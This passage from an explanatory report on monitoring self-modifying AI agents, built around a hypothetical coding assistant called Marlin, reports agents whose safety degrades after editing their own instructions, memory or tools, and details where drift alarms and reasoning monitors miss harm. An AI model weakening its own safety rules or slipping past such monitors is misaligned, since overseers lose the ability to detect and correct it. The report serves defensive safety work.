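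A limit on changes in behaviour is more relevant, but it covers only the behaviour that the team tests. It should also apply to the total change since the last full evaluation. If Marlin refuses 99% of malicious requests and each update is allowed to lower that rate by 1% of its current value, 34 updates in a week could lower it to about 70% without breaking the rule.

The experiments suggest that a fixed part of the system may not keep control of the rest as it learns, which is a problem for designers who would rely on the fixed part for safety. The agents that Das and colleagues tested had fixed weights but still failed more often after changing their own instructions, memory or tools. In some cases, a new rule to "always" do something overrode the original safety instructions. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

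Developers can also check what an agent saves. Mao and colleagues built a system that looks for unsafe steps when an agent writes a skill, and ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent reuses them. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The system also made the agent less useful there, because it deleted some steps that later tasks needed. A second version tested repairs on harmless tasks before accepting them, which kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness but allowed slightly more harm than the first.

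Warning the agent helped less. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Additional safety training for a model that had trained itself raised its safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. None of these measures fully restored the earlier level of safety.

### Deciding when to test again

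Marlin's assumption log sets a review date and requires an earlier review if the company changes the weights or standing instructions. For a system that keeps learning, the team can add other triggers for an early review, such as a new tool, an unfamiliar group of users or an incident. A fixed schedule alone could miss a sudden change like the one that followed the refund. But if the triggers are too sensitive, staff will spend their time repeating tests and may stop taking alarms seriously.

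*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a trigger that ignores harmless changes. The method tracks the average loss after release, such as the share of faulty edits, and compares it with the loss before release. If more customers start writing to Marlin in Portuguese but Marlin makes no more mistakes than before, nobody needs to intervene.

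Both figures are uncertain, so the method uses an upper bound on the original loss and a lower bound on the current one. It raises an alarm when:

lower bound on current loss > upper bound on original loss + tolerance

For example, staff check a sample of Marlin's edits before release and find that 4% are faulty, with an upper bound of 5% on the fault rate. The team decides to tolerate an increase of 2 percentage points, so the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the fault rate in real use exceeds 7%. The test is anytime-valid, so the team can check it every day.

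The method needs correct answers for at least some cases, and these may arrive late or never. It also requires a loss with a known maximum, so it can't track the logarithmic score. If conditions keep changing, it tests the average loss since release, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose 4% of Marlin's edits are faulty for 100 days, and then 14% are. With the same number of edits each day, the average wouldn't exceed 7% until day 43 of the decline, and the lower bound would take even longer to exceed it.

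To catch recent changes sooner, the team can start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. This option, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, gives up the fixed limit on false alarms, so the team has to plan for how often false alarms will occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a method of this kind detects more harmful changes sooner on average. A small decline would therefore take longest to detect, and it could still cause a lot of harm in a product with many users.

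*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also controls false alarms while trying to detect harmful changes quickly. It too tests the average loss since monitoring began, so a team using it should look separately at recent results.

### Checks on internal mechanisms

Examining a model's internals might let developers detect some changes before they affect its behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine is modifying itself. For example, if researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might also notice the refusal mechanism weakening while the model still passed its tests.

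The essay acknowledges that nobody has the tools to do this reliably. Current methods describe a fixed model, but researchers would need to know whether a feature still has the same function after a million updates. Even if all 50 features kept their functions, the model might have learned to produce harmful answers without activating them. The check would also miss harm caused by a saved tool or note, since the weights could be unchanged.

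Reading a model's written reasoning is more practical for now. Das and colleagues built a monitor that searches the reasoning for risks that the agent has noticed but not dealt with. On test sessions with one model, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when agents had changed their instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when they had changed their tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool can look harmless even if the tool contains a dangerous flaw, so developers also need to inspect the tools and their outputs.

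### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for medical devices whose software will change after approval. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

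According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The manufacturer therefore sets the conditions for an update before it has a finished one that it wants to release.

A similar plan for Marlin might allow weekly retraining on edits that customers kept for at least 30 days. Every new version would have to pass tests that the training team has never seen, and refuse malicious requests at least as often as the last fully evaluated version. The plan would also list what could go wrong, such as Marlin learning one large customer's bad habits, and name the person who would restore the previous version.

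The procedure suits changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. A company can plan to retrain a chest-scan model on images from new hospitals, because the task stays the same. An agent that writes its own tools may acquire abilities that nobody listed in advance, and a plan broad enough to cover all of them would hardly restrict it. If Marlin wrote a tool for transferring money, the company should treat that as a new product and test it before any customer could use it.

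A plan can also go out of date while the manufacturer is still following it. Marlin's 30-day rule assumes that customers remove bad code within a month. If customers start accepting edits without reading them, faulty code will stay in their projects and Marlin will learn from it, even though every update complies with the plan. The team would need experts to review a random sample of the kept edits, and would need to stop retraining if too many were faulty.
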